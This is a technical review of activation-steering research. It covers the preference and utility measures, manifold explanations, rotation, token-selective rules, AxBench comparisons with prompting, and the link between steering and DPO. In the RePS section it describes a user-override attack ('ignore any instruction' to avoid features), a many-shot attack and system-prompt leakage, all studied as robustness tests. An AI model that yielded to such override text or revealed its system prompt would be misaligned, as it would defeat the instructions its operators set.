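A steered model can fail in two different ways. Asked for a positive restaurant review, it might write a sensible but negative one, or it might write "food food wonderful". Xu and colleagues measure these failures separately. For a query q, they take a positive answer A₊ and a negative answer A₋, and assume that each answer's probability is a product of two parts:

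P(A₊ | q) = P(u | q) · P(+ | q)
P(A₋ | q) = P(u | q) · P(− | q)

P(u | q) is the probability that the model gives a valid answer at all. P(+ | q) and P(− | q) describe which way it leans if it does, and they add up to one. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(u | q), which leaves the lean. Adding the two equations leaves P(u | q). This gives two measures:

preference log-odds = log [ P(A₊ | q) / P(A₋ | q) ]

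utility log-odds = log [ (P(A₊ | q) + P(A₋ | q)) / (1 − P(A₊ | q) − P(A₋ | q)) ]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unsteered model gives the positive review a probability of 0.06 and the negative one 0.02. Its preference log-odds are 1.10 and its utility log-odds are −2.44. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.03 and 0.001, the preference log-odds rise to 3.40 and the utility log-odds fall to −3.44. The model now favours the positive review over the negative one much more strongly, but it is less likely to write either.

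This measure of utility counts only the two reference answers, so an equally good review in different words counts as a failure. A fall in utility could therefore mean that the text has become incoherent, or only that the model is now more likely to use other wording.

Xu and colleagues varied the steering strength α in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, using questions about psychopathy and power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench. In most cases, the preference log-odds followed a similar curve. Near α = 0, they changed in proportion to the strength. The curve then bent and flattened, after which more strength made little difference.

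Utility was usually highest near α = 0 and fell, then levelled off, as the vector was added or subtracted more strongly. A small nonzero α sometimes raised utility slightly. Scaling fine-tuned weights and LoRA adapters in the same way produced similar curves, so the trade-off is not specific to steering vectors.

### Why strong steering might break the text

Xu and colleagues explain both curves with an activation manifold, a thin region of the hidden-state space that contains the states a model normally produces. A small shift keeps the state near this region, but a large one moves it so far away that the later layers can't decode it reliably, because they didn't process such states in training.

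Two assumptions support this account. One is that the hidden states for inputs the model handles well almost always lie on or near such a region. The other is that decoding gets worse with distance from the region, and that this accounts for most of the damage from steering. Xu and colleagues describe the loss with a factor D, which is 1 when decoding is fully reliable and approaches 0 far from the region:

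D(α) = ( 1 + (α − α₀)² / w )^(−p)

Here α₀ is the strength at which the steered state comes closest to the region. The width w determines how far the state can move before D falls noticeably, and p determines how steep the fall is. All three can differ between positive and negative α. The two measures then become

preference log-odds = (kα + r) · D(α) + b

utility log-odds = g · D(α) + b′

The other letters are constants that the researchers fit to the data. The term kα is the vector's direct effect on preference. The utility formula has no such term because Xu and colleagues assume that a preference vector has almost no direct effect on utility.

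To see how the formulas behave, we can reuse the toy line −0.8 + 2α, with α₀ = 0, w = 4, p = 1, g = 5 and both b and b′ set to 0:

| α | D | Straight line | Preference log-odds | Utility log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.8 | −0.80 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.96 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 3.2 | 1.60 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 7.2 | 1.44 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 15.2 | 0.89 | 0.3 |

Raising the strength from 1 to 2 still increases preference but considerably reduces utility. Raising it from 2 to 4 reduces utility further without increasing preference.

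The curves fit the measurements well. R², the share of variation that a curve accounts for, was above 0.95 in most settings, and the lowest value was 0.83. Some fits to held-out test questions were worse, including one with an R² of 0.70.

A good fit is only weak evidence for the explanation, though. The preference formula has nine adjustable constants, enough to match many smooth curves. The toy model with normalisation has no region of decodable states, yet it also produces a curve of exactly this form, with p = ½ and b = 0, because dividing by ‖h + αv‖ has the same effect as multiplying by D. So we can't tell from the fit whether the curve bends because the state has left the manifold or because the model rescales it.

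Support for the manifold has to come from other measurements. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared straight-line distances between activations with distances along the space the activations occupy. The two differed substantially, by amounts that depended on the concept. Steering along a curve worked better than steering along a straight line, particularly where the difference was large, as we would expect if long straight shifts move activations out of the region they usually occupy.

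Gao, Zhang and colleagues propose another explanation, that each prompt has its own best direction towards a concept and a vector averaged over many prompts deviates from it. The size of the deviation is predictable, but whether it helps or hinders steering on a particular prompt is not. In their tests on 100 concepts, the share of outputs expressing the concept rose with steering strength, then fell as more of the text became corrupted. Their explanation could also account for why a strength that suits one prompt ruins the reply to another, a difference that an average curve like D(α) doesn't show.

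Xu and colleagues also used their analysis to design a training objective, SPLIT. It keeps both answers probable, which protects utility, and stops rewarding preference once the preference log-odds reach a set margin. They compared SPLIT and RePS vectors on AxBench, using a combined score from 0 to 2 for concept, instruction-following and fluency. SPLIT scored 1.65 in both models, while RePS scored 1.56 in Gemma and 1.64 in Qwen. These gains are small for a test with only 80 prompts.

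### Rotating the state instead of lengthening it

Adding a long vector usually increases the hidden state's norm as well as changing its direction. If unusual states cause the damage, it might be safer to change only the direction. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* supports this by reporting that hidden states at a given layer have nearly the same norm for different inputs. Its method restores the original norm after steering.

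Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, write the rotation as

h' = ‖h‖ ( γ v̂ + √(1 − γ²) n )

Here v̂ is the unit vector in the steering direction, and n is the unit vector perpendicular to v̂ in the plane of h and v̂, on the same side as h. The number γ is the cosine of the angle between the new state and v̂, so γ = 1 would point the state along v̂.

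In the toy model, h has length 1.02. Rotating it to γ = 0.7 gives (0.91, 0.47, 0) and a probability of 0.61 for "yes". Adding 0.71v to h instead gives (1.26, 0.65, 0), which points in the same direction but is 39% longer, and a probability of 0.65.

Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether the length (norm) of the hidden states matters when steering truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained only on the direction of the hidden states were about as accurate as probes trained on the full states, while probes trained only on the norm were near chance. The concepts therefore seem to be represented in the direction, as advocates of rotation assume.

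Although rotation kept the norm fixed, at γ = 0.7 it raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, much more than an addition that reached the same angle. It also lowered MMLU scores more. Making the rotated state 20% longer reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the steering scores by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

They hypothesise that strong rotation leaves too little room for the other information in the state. At γ = 0.7, the part at right angles to v̂ has only 71% of the state's total length. The state's length doesn't affect the update the next layer computes, because the layer normalises its input first. But the layer adds that update to the unnormalised state, and an update of a given size changes a longer state proportionally less, which may be how the extra length protects the remaining information.

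The experiment tested steering only at a layer three-quarters of the way through each network, so the result may not hold at the middle layers, where steering usually works best. Norms also varied much more in the Gemma model than in most Llama and Qwen models, which weakens the case for preserving norms in every model.

Other comparisons are mixed. *GGSS* (2026) compared addition and rotation for reducing bias in vision-language models and found no clear difference at 4 and 7 billion parameters. In a 12-billion-parameter model, rotation reduced bias more and preserved a general benchmark score that addition lowered by 6.3 points.

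Rotation can also be harder to tune. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (Chen, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) applied both rotation and addition while fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Rotation had the higher peak accuracy, but accuracy fell to 0% when the state was rotated all the way to the target direction. Addition worked over a wider range of strengths.

### Steering only the tokens that need it

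Fixed addition gives an honest token the same push as a dishonest one. Herbster and colleagues avoid this by measuring how far each token's hidden state already lies along the steering direction, ρ = h · v̂. If ρ is at or above a threshold m, taken from the classifier that produced the direction, they leave the token alone. If it is below m, they apply one of two rules:

- **Target rule:** h' = h + (s − ρ) v̂, which moves the token to a fixed value s.
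- **Mirror rule:** h' = h + 2α(m − ρ) v̂, which reflects the token across the threshold when α = 1 and moves it further when α is larger.

The target is s = μ₊ + ασ₊, where μ₊ and σ₊ are the mean and standard deviation of ρ for the honest training responses. CDAS also sets the value along a direction, but without a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 2 and the target is 5. The rules then change three tokens as follows:

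| Original ρ | Fixed addition of 3 | Target rule | Mirror rule, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.9 | 4.9 | 5 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

When a token is just below the threshold, the target rule moves it a long way, past tokens that were already above the threshold, while the mirror rule makes only a small correction.

Herbster and colleagues tested the rules on Llama 3.3 70B with the malicious system prompts, steering every token. They chose settings that kept coherence to at least 90% of its level under a normal prompt. The model's MMLU score was 82.2 without steering.

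| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompt, unsteered | 24 | 94 | – | 25 | 88 | – |
| Fixed addition | 75 | 89 | about 69 | 78 | 87 | about 75 |
| Target rule | 77 | 87 | 65.8 | 75 | 91 | 78.3 |
| Mirror rule | 62 | 89 | 78.9 | 71 | 95 | 82.1 |

The selective rules produced clearly more coherent text when steering compassion, but not when steering honesty. The mirror rule preserved MMLU scores best, but it also changed both traits least, so part of its advantage may come from weaker steering. In Qwen3.6 27B, fixed addition raised the honesty score to 80, compared with 66 for the target rule and 54 for the mirror rule, and coherence was 92 or 93 for all three.

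The selective rules had a clearer advantage in longer conversations. In ten-turn exchanges where another copy of Llama played a distressed user, coherence declined under fixed addition but held up under both selective rules. The share of four-token sequences repeated within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% with fixed addition, rose less with the target rule and stayed stable with the mirror rule.

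How selective these rules are depends on their threshold. On Llama, the hidden states for ordinary questions, including those in MMLU, often fell near or below the honesty threshold. The target rule therefore pushed tokens that needed no correction, and Herbster and colleagues attribute its 16-point loss on MMLU to this. The push was also very large, because the best honesty setting placed the target 36 standard deviations above the average for honest responses. This is less extreme than it sounds, since single tokens vary more than response averages, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea of returning a token to its normal range.

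## Testing whether steering works and comparing it with prompting and fine-tuning

A test of steering has to check that the vector reliably changes the model's behaviour and compare it with prompting and fine-tuning. Even a reliable vector may not be worth using, because a user who wants a formal tone, for example, can ask for one in the prompt, and a developer can fine-tune the model to adopt it.

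### What a fair test needs

The test prompts must not be ones used to build the vector, and some should come from a different task. A vector built from questions about exercise and coffee may partly encode how the model answers such questions, and it may have much less effect when the model summarises a news story.

Both adding and subtracting a vector helps show whether its direction matters. If text becomes more emotional in both cases, the direction probably has little to do with emotion. The test should also include a random vector of the same length for comparison.

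The test should include written answers as well as multiple-choice questions, because the two can give opposite results, as they did for CAA in Bounhar and colleagues' Portuguese tests. Written answers also need a coherence score and a check that they still do what the user asked.

The prompting baseline needs as much care as the steering vector. When Wu and colleagues prompted Gemma models to include a concept in their replies, scores rose with the length limit and were highest on average at 768 tokens. A test that cuts replies off at 128 tokens therefore underrates prompting.

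### AxBench: prompting comes first

AxBench, which a group led by Stanford researchers released in January 2025, made this comparison on a large scale. It tests whether a model can work a given concept into its answer to an unrelated request. For example, it pairs the concept "terms related to online gambling and casinos" with a request to list some minor houses from *A Song of Ice and Fire*. A successful answer names the houses but describes them in terms of card games and slot machines.

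The benchmark has 500 concepts for each of two layers in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. For each concept, the model answers ten requests at a range of steering strengths. Five of the requests serve to choose the strength and the other five to test it. A judge model then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for following the request and for fluency, and the final score is the harmonic mean:

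score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

If any of the three scores is 0, the final score is 0. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives examples from its own experiments with AxBench. When the model was steered towards alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French, it answered "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly. This answer scored 2 for the concept, 2 for the request and 1 for fluency, which gave a final score of 1.5. When the model was steered towards China and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, it wrote a guide to Beijing. That answer scored 2 for the concept but 0 for the request, so its final score was 0.

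In the prompting baseline, another language model writes an instruction to include the concept, sometimes with examples. The table compares this baseline with the original AxBench results for three other methods and with the later RePS results of Wu and colleagues. LoReFT is a fine-tuning method that trains small matrices to edit the hidden states of the prompt.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
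|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.49 | 1.55 |
| LoReFT | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.76 | – | – |
| Difference in means | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.16 | – | – |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.14 | – | – |
| RePS vector | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| RePS with LoRA | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

In the original results, prompting had the highest average and LoReFT came second. The two were level on the smaller model, so prompting's lead came entirely from the larger one. Steering with the difference in means scored far below both.

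Part of the gap may come from AxBench's training data. For concepts related to mathematics, the training requests came from mathematics datasets, but the test requests were general. This mismatch puts trained methods at a disadvantage but doesn't affect prompting. Wu and colleagues removed it when they moved to the newer Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters.

### RePS and the gap that remains

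Training with RePS beat prompting only in the 2-billion-parameter model. The RePS vector at the better layer reached 83% of prompting's score in the 9- and 12-billion-parameter models, and 82% in the 27-billion-parameter model.

The large jump in scores between the 9- and 12-billion-parameter models is weak evidence that steering improves with size, because Wu and colleagues also raised the length limit from 128 to 768 tokens, changed the training data and used a smaller set of 100 concepts. Prompting scores jumped too. Between 12 and 27 billion parameters, where these settings stayed the same, the vector's score rose by only 0.04 and prompting's by 0.06.

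Wu and colleagues also tested whether the vectors could keep a concept out of the text. They subtracted the vector while a prompt asked for the concept, and compared the results with those from a system prompt that told the model to avoid the concept. The system prompt worked better in every model. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the system prompt scored 1.26 and the RePS vector scored 1.03.

The order reversed when the user tried to override the instruction. The model had to avoid 20 easily checked features, such as hashtags or all-capital answers, while the user told it to ignore any instruction to avoid them. A system prompt placed before the user's message scored 0.43 in the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.28 in the 27-billion-parameter one, while the RePS vector scored 0.87 and 0.73. Larger models were more vulnerable to this attack, apparently because they are better at following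 instructions, including the user's. The attack doesn't work on a vector in the same way, because the vector isn't part of the text.

The result was closer in a different attack, in which Wu and colleagues filled the prompt with up to 200 examples of answers that broke the rule. The vector still did much better than a system prompt placed before the user's message, but only about as well as one placed after it. However, the model sometimes revealed the system prompt when it came after the message.

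### What changed for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders had the lowest scores in the table, which was a disappointment for researchers who had hoped to find ready-made steering directions with them. These networks, which YaPO also uses, turn a hidden state h into feature activations z, most of them zero, and rebuild h from them:

z = σ(h W_enc + b_enc),  ĥ = z W_dec + b_dec

Here σ sets any activation below a learned threshold to zero. The W's are learned matrices and the b's are learned constants. Training penalises both the error in ĥ and the number of active features. The autoencoders in Jørgensen and Hansen's main experiments have about 131,000 features, of which only 10 or 11 are typically active for a token.

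To steer with feature f, they set its activation to a chosen value a, rebuild the hidden state, and add back the part of h that the autoencoder had failed to reproduce. The other features cancel out, which leaves

h' = h + (a − z_f) d_f

where d_f is the feature's row in W_dec. This is ordinary steering along d_f with a strength that depends on the token. If a is 300, a token with an activation of 0 gets a push of 300, and a token already at 50 gets a push of 250.

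The autoencoder learns its features without labels, so someone has to label them afterwards. AxBench used labels that a language model wrote from text that activates each feature. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that many of these labels poorly described what the features do. They replaced the labels with tags that users had given their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum.

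Jørgensen and Hansen treated each feature as a detector for each tag. A feature predicted that a post had the tag if it was active on more than a certain share of the post's words. The match was good if the feature predicted the tag for most posts that had it and for few others. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with little apparent influence on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches. For each feature, they chose a steering strength from 20 values.

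With these changes, features from several forums scored about as well as LoRA fine-tuning did in AxBench on Gemma 2 9B. They came close to prompting on the concept score alone, but their overall scores were still lower. Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge this, although the paper's full title says that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

The comparison with LoRA is also less favourable to steering than it looks, because the concepts changed. AxBench tests whether a method can steer towards concepts on a fixed list, but Jørgensen and Hansen started with the features and kept the concepts that matched them best. Prompting scores rose on the new concepts too, possibly because the simpler labels were easier for the model to interpret, and LoRA might have improved if they had retrained it on the new concepts. The results are better evidence that the old labels were bad than that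 steering compares well with LoRA. Even when they removed the filter for influence on the output, the features that best matched a tag usually steered the text towards it.

### Thirty-six writing styles

AxBench tests concepts that few people would want in an answer. Subbiah and colleagues tested preferences that users might have, using their 36 tuned vectors for writing style in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They first measured the styles on short questions like those used to produce the vectors. Many styles failed even this most favourable test. Qwen's failures were more often incoherent, while Llama's more often showed too little of the style.

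Six styles were among the ten most effective in both models: bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capital letters for emphasis. Another six were among the ten least effective in both: tweets, screenplays, rhyme, question-and-answer format, third-person narration and conditional sentences. Emojis worked very well in Qwen but not in Llama, and words like "buzz" and "splash" worked well in Llama but not in Qwen.

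Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for styles the model already tends to use and that affect the whole text. Rhyme, for example, matters mainly at the ends of lines, but the vector pushes every token in the same direction. This explanation is plausible, though using capital letters for emphasis also affects only a few words.

They then used the same vectors for 125 summaries and 100 emails, based on sources such as news articles, film reviews and scientific papers. Many styles became much weaker, especially in summaries, where an impersonal text may leave less room for style. Second-person narration and headers transferred badly in both models. The tweet style became much stronger, perhaps because a summary is already more like a tweet than an answer about public speaking is. GPT-4.1-mini had scored the earlier answers from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o scored the summaries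 and emails from −2 to 2, so some of the apparent loss may come from the change in scoring.

### Combining vectors

A user may want an email to be formal, assertive and short all at once. Subbiah and colleagues compared four ways to apply several vectors:

- **Orthogonalised:** remove from the second vector the part that lies along the first, then add both at full strength. With v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (1, 1), the second vector becomes (0, 1).
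- **Different layers:** add each vector at its own best layer.
- **Tuned mean:** multiply each vector by its tuned strength and add the average.
- **Unit norm:** scale every vector to length 1, average them and multiply by one shared strength α.

If two vectors have different best layers, the orthogonalised and tuned-mean methods add each vector at its own best layer, so the first three methods partly overlap. The table shows results for pairs of styles on the original short questions. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the change is relative to steering with one vector at a time.

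| Method | Qwen: style | Change | Coherence | Llama: style | Change | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | 46.8 | −28.5 | 36.8 | 56.5 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 49.9 | −26.6 | 40.5 | 53.0 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | 45.4 | −29.9 | 47.9 | 52.3 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | 36.5 | −40.1 | 97.0 | 46.2 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | 56.4 | −20.1 | 75.9 | 49.2 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

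Style scores fell by at least 15 points with every method. Only the unit-norm method kept average coherence above 75, the threshold used in tuning. One style in a pair also tended to dominate the other. With the unit-norm method at layer 20, the two styles scored 63 and 50 on average in Qwen, and 56 and 43 in Llama.

Some of the loss under the unit-norm method comes from weaker steering rather than from a conflict between the vectors. Its formula is

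h' = h + α (v̂₁ + v̂₂ + … + v̂ₙ) / n

so each vector gets a push of α/n. Since α was twice the average length of the unscaled vectors, this amounts to a strength of about 1 for each of two vectors and about 0.5 for each of four, while the tuning of single vectors had tried strengths of up to 5.

This dilution would also explain the results with three and four vectors on the summaries and emails. Under the unit-norm method, style scores fell as more vectors were added, but coherence rose. Subbiah and colleagues conclude that α probably needs to increase with the number of vectors. The other methods became incoherent, and with four vectors most methods had average style scores of zero or below, which means the judge saw no sign of the requested styles or saw their opposite. The experiments don't include a prompt asking for the same four styles, so they don't show whether prompting would have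 worked better.

### Concept vectors in larger and newer models

A more optimistic account comes from Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, which the journal *Science* published in February 2026. They extracted vectors for hundreds of concepts with a recursive feature machine. This method trains a classifier f to recognise a concept from hidden states, then measures which directions affect the classifier most:

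M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(h_i) ∇f(h_i)ᵀ

The gradient ∇f(h_i) points in the direction in which the classifier's output rises fastest at hidden state h_i. The matrix M collects these directions over n examples. The method uses M to stretch the hidden states along the directions that most affect the classifier's output, then retrains the classifier and repeats. The concept vector is the direction that M weights most heavily after the last round. Unlike logistic regression, the classifier can be nonlinear, but the result is still a single direction to add to the hidden states.

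UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements* reports that newer and larger models were easier to steer, although the team did not test closed commercial models. Radhakrishnan told MIT News that the steering method can activate concepts in ways that prompting can't.

This contradicts AxBench less than it seems to. A vector can bring out some behaviours that prompts miss and still do worse than prompting on average. Steering may also work better in larger models without catching up with prompting, because prompting works better in them too. The RePS scores at 12 and 27 billion parameters fit this pattern.

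### Training the steered behaviour into the weights

A developer can also use a steering vector during training and then discard it. People running the finished model then don't need to access its hidden states or choose a steering strength for each prompt.

*VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses steering to solve a problem in reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer wants a model to explain its answers at an expert level. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If all the responses are at about the same level, a reward for expertise gives the algorithm little to learn from.

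VSPO creates the missing variety by steering. The researchers take 200 of the model's own responses, have a stronger model rewrite each one in an expert and an elementary style, and compute a difference in means. During training, the model answers each question at several strengths, such as −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. The reward for a response is

r = correctness + wα

where α is the steering strength and w sets how much the style matters. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. With w = 1 and invented results for correctness, this gives:

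| Strength α | Correct? | Reward | Relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | yes | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| −0.15 | no | −0.15 | −1.58 |
| 0 | yes | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 0.15 | yes | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| 0.3 | no | 0.30 | −0.63 |

The update makes the unsteered model more likely to write the responses with positive values. It raises the probability of the correct response at 0.15 the most. The most strongly steered response does not benefit because its answer was wrong.

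Zhang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 4B, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge of expertise. These are the results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where a high level means a more expert explanation:

| Method | Expert: level | Accuracy | Elementary: level | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.3 | 44.0% | 26.3 | 44.0% |
| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers | 45.0 | 66.3% | 21.4 | 64.9% |
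| The same, followed by GRPO | 29.1 | 71.6% | 28.0 | 67.5% |
| GRPO with a reward for style | 30.6 | 63.5% | 25.8 | 60.1% |
| GRPO with a style instruction during sampling | 30.5 | 59.2% | 26.1 | 52.9% |
| VSPO | 64.3 | 75.4% | 12.4 | 73.7% |

VSPO changed the style most and had the highest accuracy. Most of the rise in accuracy isn't due to steering, since fine-tuning followed by GRPO reached 71.6% without it. On the MATH benchmark, VSPO's lead in accuracy was larger, but its lead in style was small, with an elementary score of 19.9 compared with 20.1 for GRPO with a style instruction.

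The method also made the model less likely to follow misleading statements in the prompt. The original model answered such prompts correctly only 23.6% of the time, so many groups of responses contained no correct one to reinforce. Steering made answers independent of the misleading statements more common during training, and accuracy rose to 64.2%.

VSPO depends on a good vector because the style part of its reward is the steering strength, with no check that a response generated at strength 0.3 is actually more expert. A vector that encoded length instead of expertise would presumably have trained the model to write longer answers. Zhang and colleagues prove that VSPO can learn faster than GRPO with a style reward in a simplified problem, but only if steering shifts enough probability towards the best response. In their experiments, the original vector kept working as the weights changed.

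### Steering during training to leave something out

In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, Chen and colleagues also add vectors during training, but for a different purpose. When a model learns from reference answers, it has to imitate text that it wouldn't have written. For each question, Chen and colleagues compute the model's average hidden state as it reads the reference answer and subtract its average hidden state as it reads its own answer. They then shift the hidden states in this direction while the model trains on the reference answer, and remove the shift afterwards.

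Over three runs, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 1.5B on school mathematics to 62.8%, from 58.8% with the same fine-tuning but no vector. Random vectors lowered accuracy by about 4 points, so the direction mattered. The largest gain, from 18.1% to 33.5%, came when the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned competition mathematics from a teacher that writes out long chains of reasoning. Part of that gain repaired damage from an unsuitable teacher, since in the single-run comparison the same student reached 41.6% without steering when it learned from a teacher that writes shorter answers.

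Adding the vector again at test time lowered accuracy, whereas it should have done little harm or even helped if training had taught the model to imitate the vector. Chen and colleagues think the vector supplies the style of the reference answers during training, which leaves the weights free to learn what makes the answers correct. The change in the hidden states from training supports this, since it was almost at right angles to the vector, with a cosine similarity of about −0.05. When the model was trained without steering, the change pointed partly along the vector. Training with a steering vector can therefore put a behaviour into the weights or keep it out of them. VSPO puts it into the weights by training the model to produce, without steering, responses it wrote with steering. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the vector is present during training, so the weights don't have to supply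 what it provides.

Chen and colleagues also used a vector to assign rewards in reinforcement learning, without adding it to the model's activations. If all eight responses to a question are wrong, GRPO gives each a relative reward of zero, and the model learns nothing from them. They computed the difference in means between correct and incorrect responses, measured how far each wrong response lay along it, and gave a small bonus to those that lay further toward the correct ones. This raised accuracy on mathematics by 0.3 to 2.7 points in three models. On programming, one model improved by about 2 points, one lost 2 and the third did not change.

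Steering also did little for programming in the supervised experiments, where the average gain over three runs was within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, the layer that worked well for the Qwen models gave almost no benefit on average, although other layers worked.

### Why the results disagree

Model size explains little of the disagreement. The studies that compare sizes find that larger models respond more to steering, but Subbiah and colleagues got very different results for the same style in two models of similar size. Jørgensen and Hansen's method worked in Gemma 2 9B but didn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well. The model family, and the quality of the autoencoder or vector available for it, seem to matter at least as much as size.

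The judge is a larger source of doubt. Jørgensen and Hansen found clear mistakes in AxBench's scoring. For example, a model steered towards "cavalry" and asked to clarify the sentence "The chicken is ready to eat" brought a hungry horse into its answer, and a model steered towards "Spain" wrote a code comment in Spanish. The judge gave both 0 for the concept. Wu and colleagues found that vectors trained without the end-of-reply marker scored highly, and suspect that the judge gives longer answers higher scores. Such errors would change the ranking only if they affected some methods more than others. In a small trial, Danish students scored some answers higher than the judge did, but Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear sign that the judge was biased against a particular method.

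The task explains more of the difference in results. In AxBench, a prompt can state exactly what the judge will look for, and the model has been trained to follow such instructions. Steering did better where prompting was less reliable, such as when a user tells the model to ignore its system prompt. It also did better when Zhang and colleagues wanted Qwen3 4B to write in an expert style. Prompting for that style made some of the explanations more elementary than the model's usual ones, while the vector moved them toward the expert style.

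## Is preference training itself a steering vector?

*D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal et al., 2025) argues that DPO acts much like a steering vector, even though DPO adjusts billions of weights and a steering vector for the same model may have only 4,096 entries. According to the paper, DPO shifts the model's hidden states by roughly the same vector whatever the prompt, and so teaches the model how to behave, "not what to believe".

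The evidence partly supports the claim that preference training acts as a steering vector. In the model tested, DPO's effect on the last layer was close to a single shared shift, and in other studies a single vector achieved much of DPO's effect. But the paper's mathematical argument doesn't show that the shift has to be shared, and the changes that produce it can be spread across much of the network. The paper's experiments also don't measure belief.

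### The derivation

The argument starts with a single choice between two next tokens, the preferred one w and the dispreferred one l. Let h(x) be the model's final hidden state after prompt x, and let e_y be the output vector the model stores for token y. The token's logit is their dot product, so the softmax gives

log π(y | x) = h(x) · e_y − log Z(x)

Z(x), the total that the softmax divides by, is the same for every candidate token, so it cancels when we subtract one log probability from the other:

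log π(w | x) − log π(l | x) = h(x) · (e_w − e_l) = h(x) · v

For example, in the toy model from the section on decoding, "yes" had the output vector (1, 0, 0), "no" had (0, 1, 0) and the hidden state was (0.2, 1, 0). If raters prefer "yes", v is (1, −1, 0) and the gap is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, the same log-odds as before.

The DPO loss compares this gap with the gap c in the frozen reference model. For one choice between two tokens, the loss and its gradient with respect to the hidden state are

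L = −log σ( β (h · v − c) )

∇L = −β σ( −β (h · v − c) ) v

The factor multiplying v in the second line is negative. Training moves against the gradient, so the loss falls fastest when h moves along v. With β = 1, the value Raina and colleagues used, the gradient is −0.5v at the start of training. As the gap widens, the gradient shrinks but keeps the same direction.

### Why no shared direction follows

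The derivation is correct, but v depends on the two tokens. Suppose one training question asks whether Paris is in France and raters prefer "yes" to "no", so v is (1, −1, 0). Another asks whether Paris is in Spain and raters prefer "no" to "yes", so v is (−1, 1, 0). These vectors add up to zero, so any fixed vector that helps with one question hurts with the other. A model can learn both only by changing how it processes the question.

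*MetaSteer* points out that the identity in the derivation doesn't imply a common direction when the token pair varies, and that a shared direction needs a further approximation. Raina and colleagues partly acknowledge this condition, writing that the updates will have low rank, meaning that they lie along only a few directions, if the vectors for different pairs cluster around a few attributes such as helpfulness and honesty. Experiments are needed to determine whether the vectors cluster this way.

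*MetaSteer* also points out that real responses have many tokens. The log probability of a whole response is a sum over its positions t:

log π(y | x) = Σ [ h_t · e(y_t) − log Z_t ]

Two responses to a prompt have the same hidden states until the first token where they differ, so the identity is exact at that token. After that, their text differs, so their hidden states and Z terms differ too. The Z terms no longer cancel, and no single v describes the whole gap.

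The gradient for a hidden state h gives the movement of h that would lower the loss on one example, but DPO can't move h directly. It changes weights shared by all prompts, and those weights determine which movements of h are possible and how they vary from one prompt to the next.

Finally, the identity holds for any model that computes its logits this way, before or after any kind of training. Even a model that DPO had completely reorganised would satisfy it, so we can't use it to judge whether the change was shallow or deep. One of the paper's tests has the same problem. Raina and colleagues computed the gradient at each point on a grid around a hidden state and found that the gradients all pointed in essentially the same direction. The formula guarantees this result when v is held fixed, because every gradient then points along −v.

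### What the shifts looked like

The better evidence comes from comparing hidden states before and after training. Raina and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with DPO on two public sets of preference pairs, one of them Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless responses. For each of N held-out prompts, they subtracted the base model's final-layer hidden state from the trained model's, and then averaged the results:

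v* = (1/N) Σ [ h_DPO(x_i) − h_base(x_i) ]

If DPO acts as a steering vector, the shift for each prompt should point in nearly the same direction as this average. It did, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.92 and 0.96.

They also applied singular value decomposition to the shifts. This finds the direction that accounts for as much of the shifts as possible, then the best direction at right angles to it, and so on. Each direction has a singular value that measures how much it accounts for. The second value was typically less than a tenth of the first, so the first direction accounted for far more of the shifts than any of the others.

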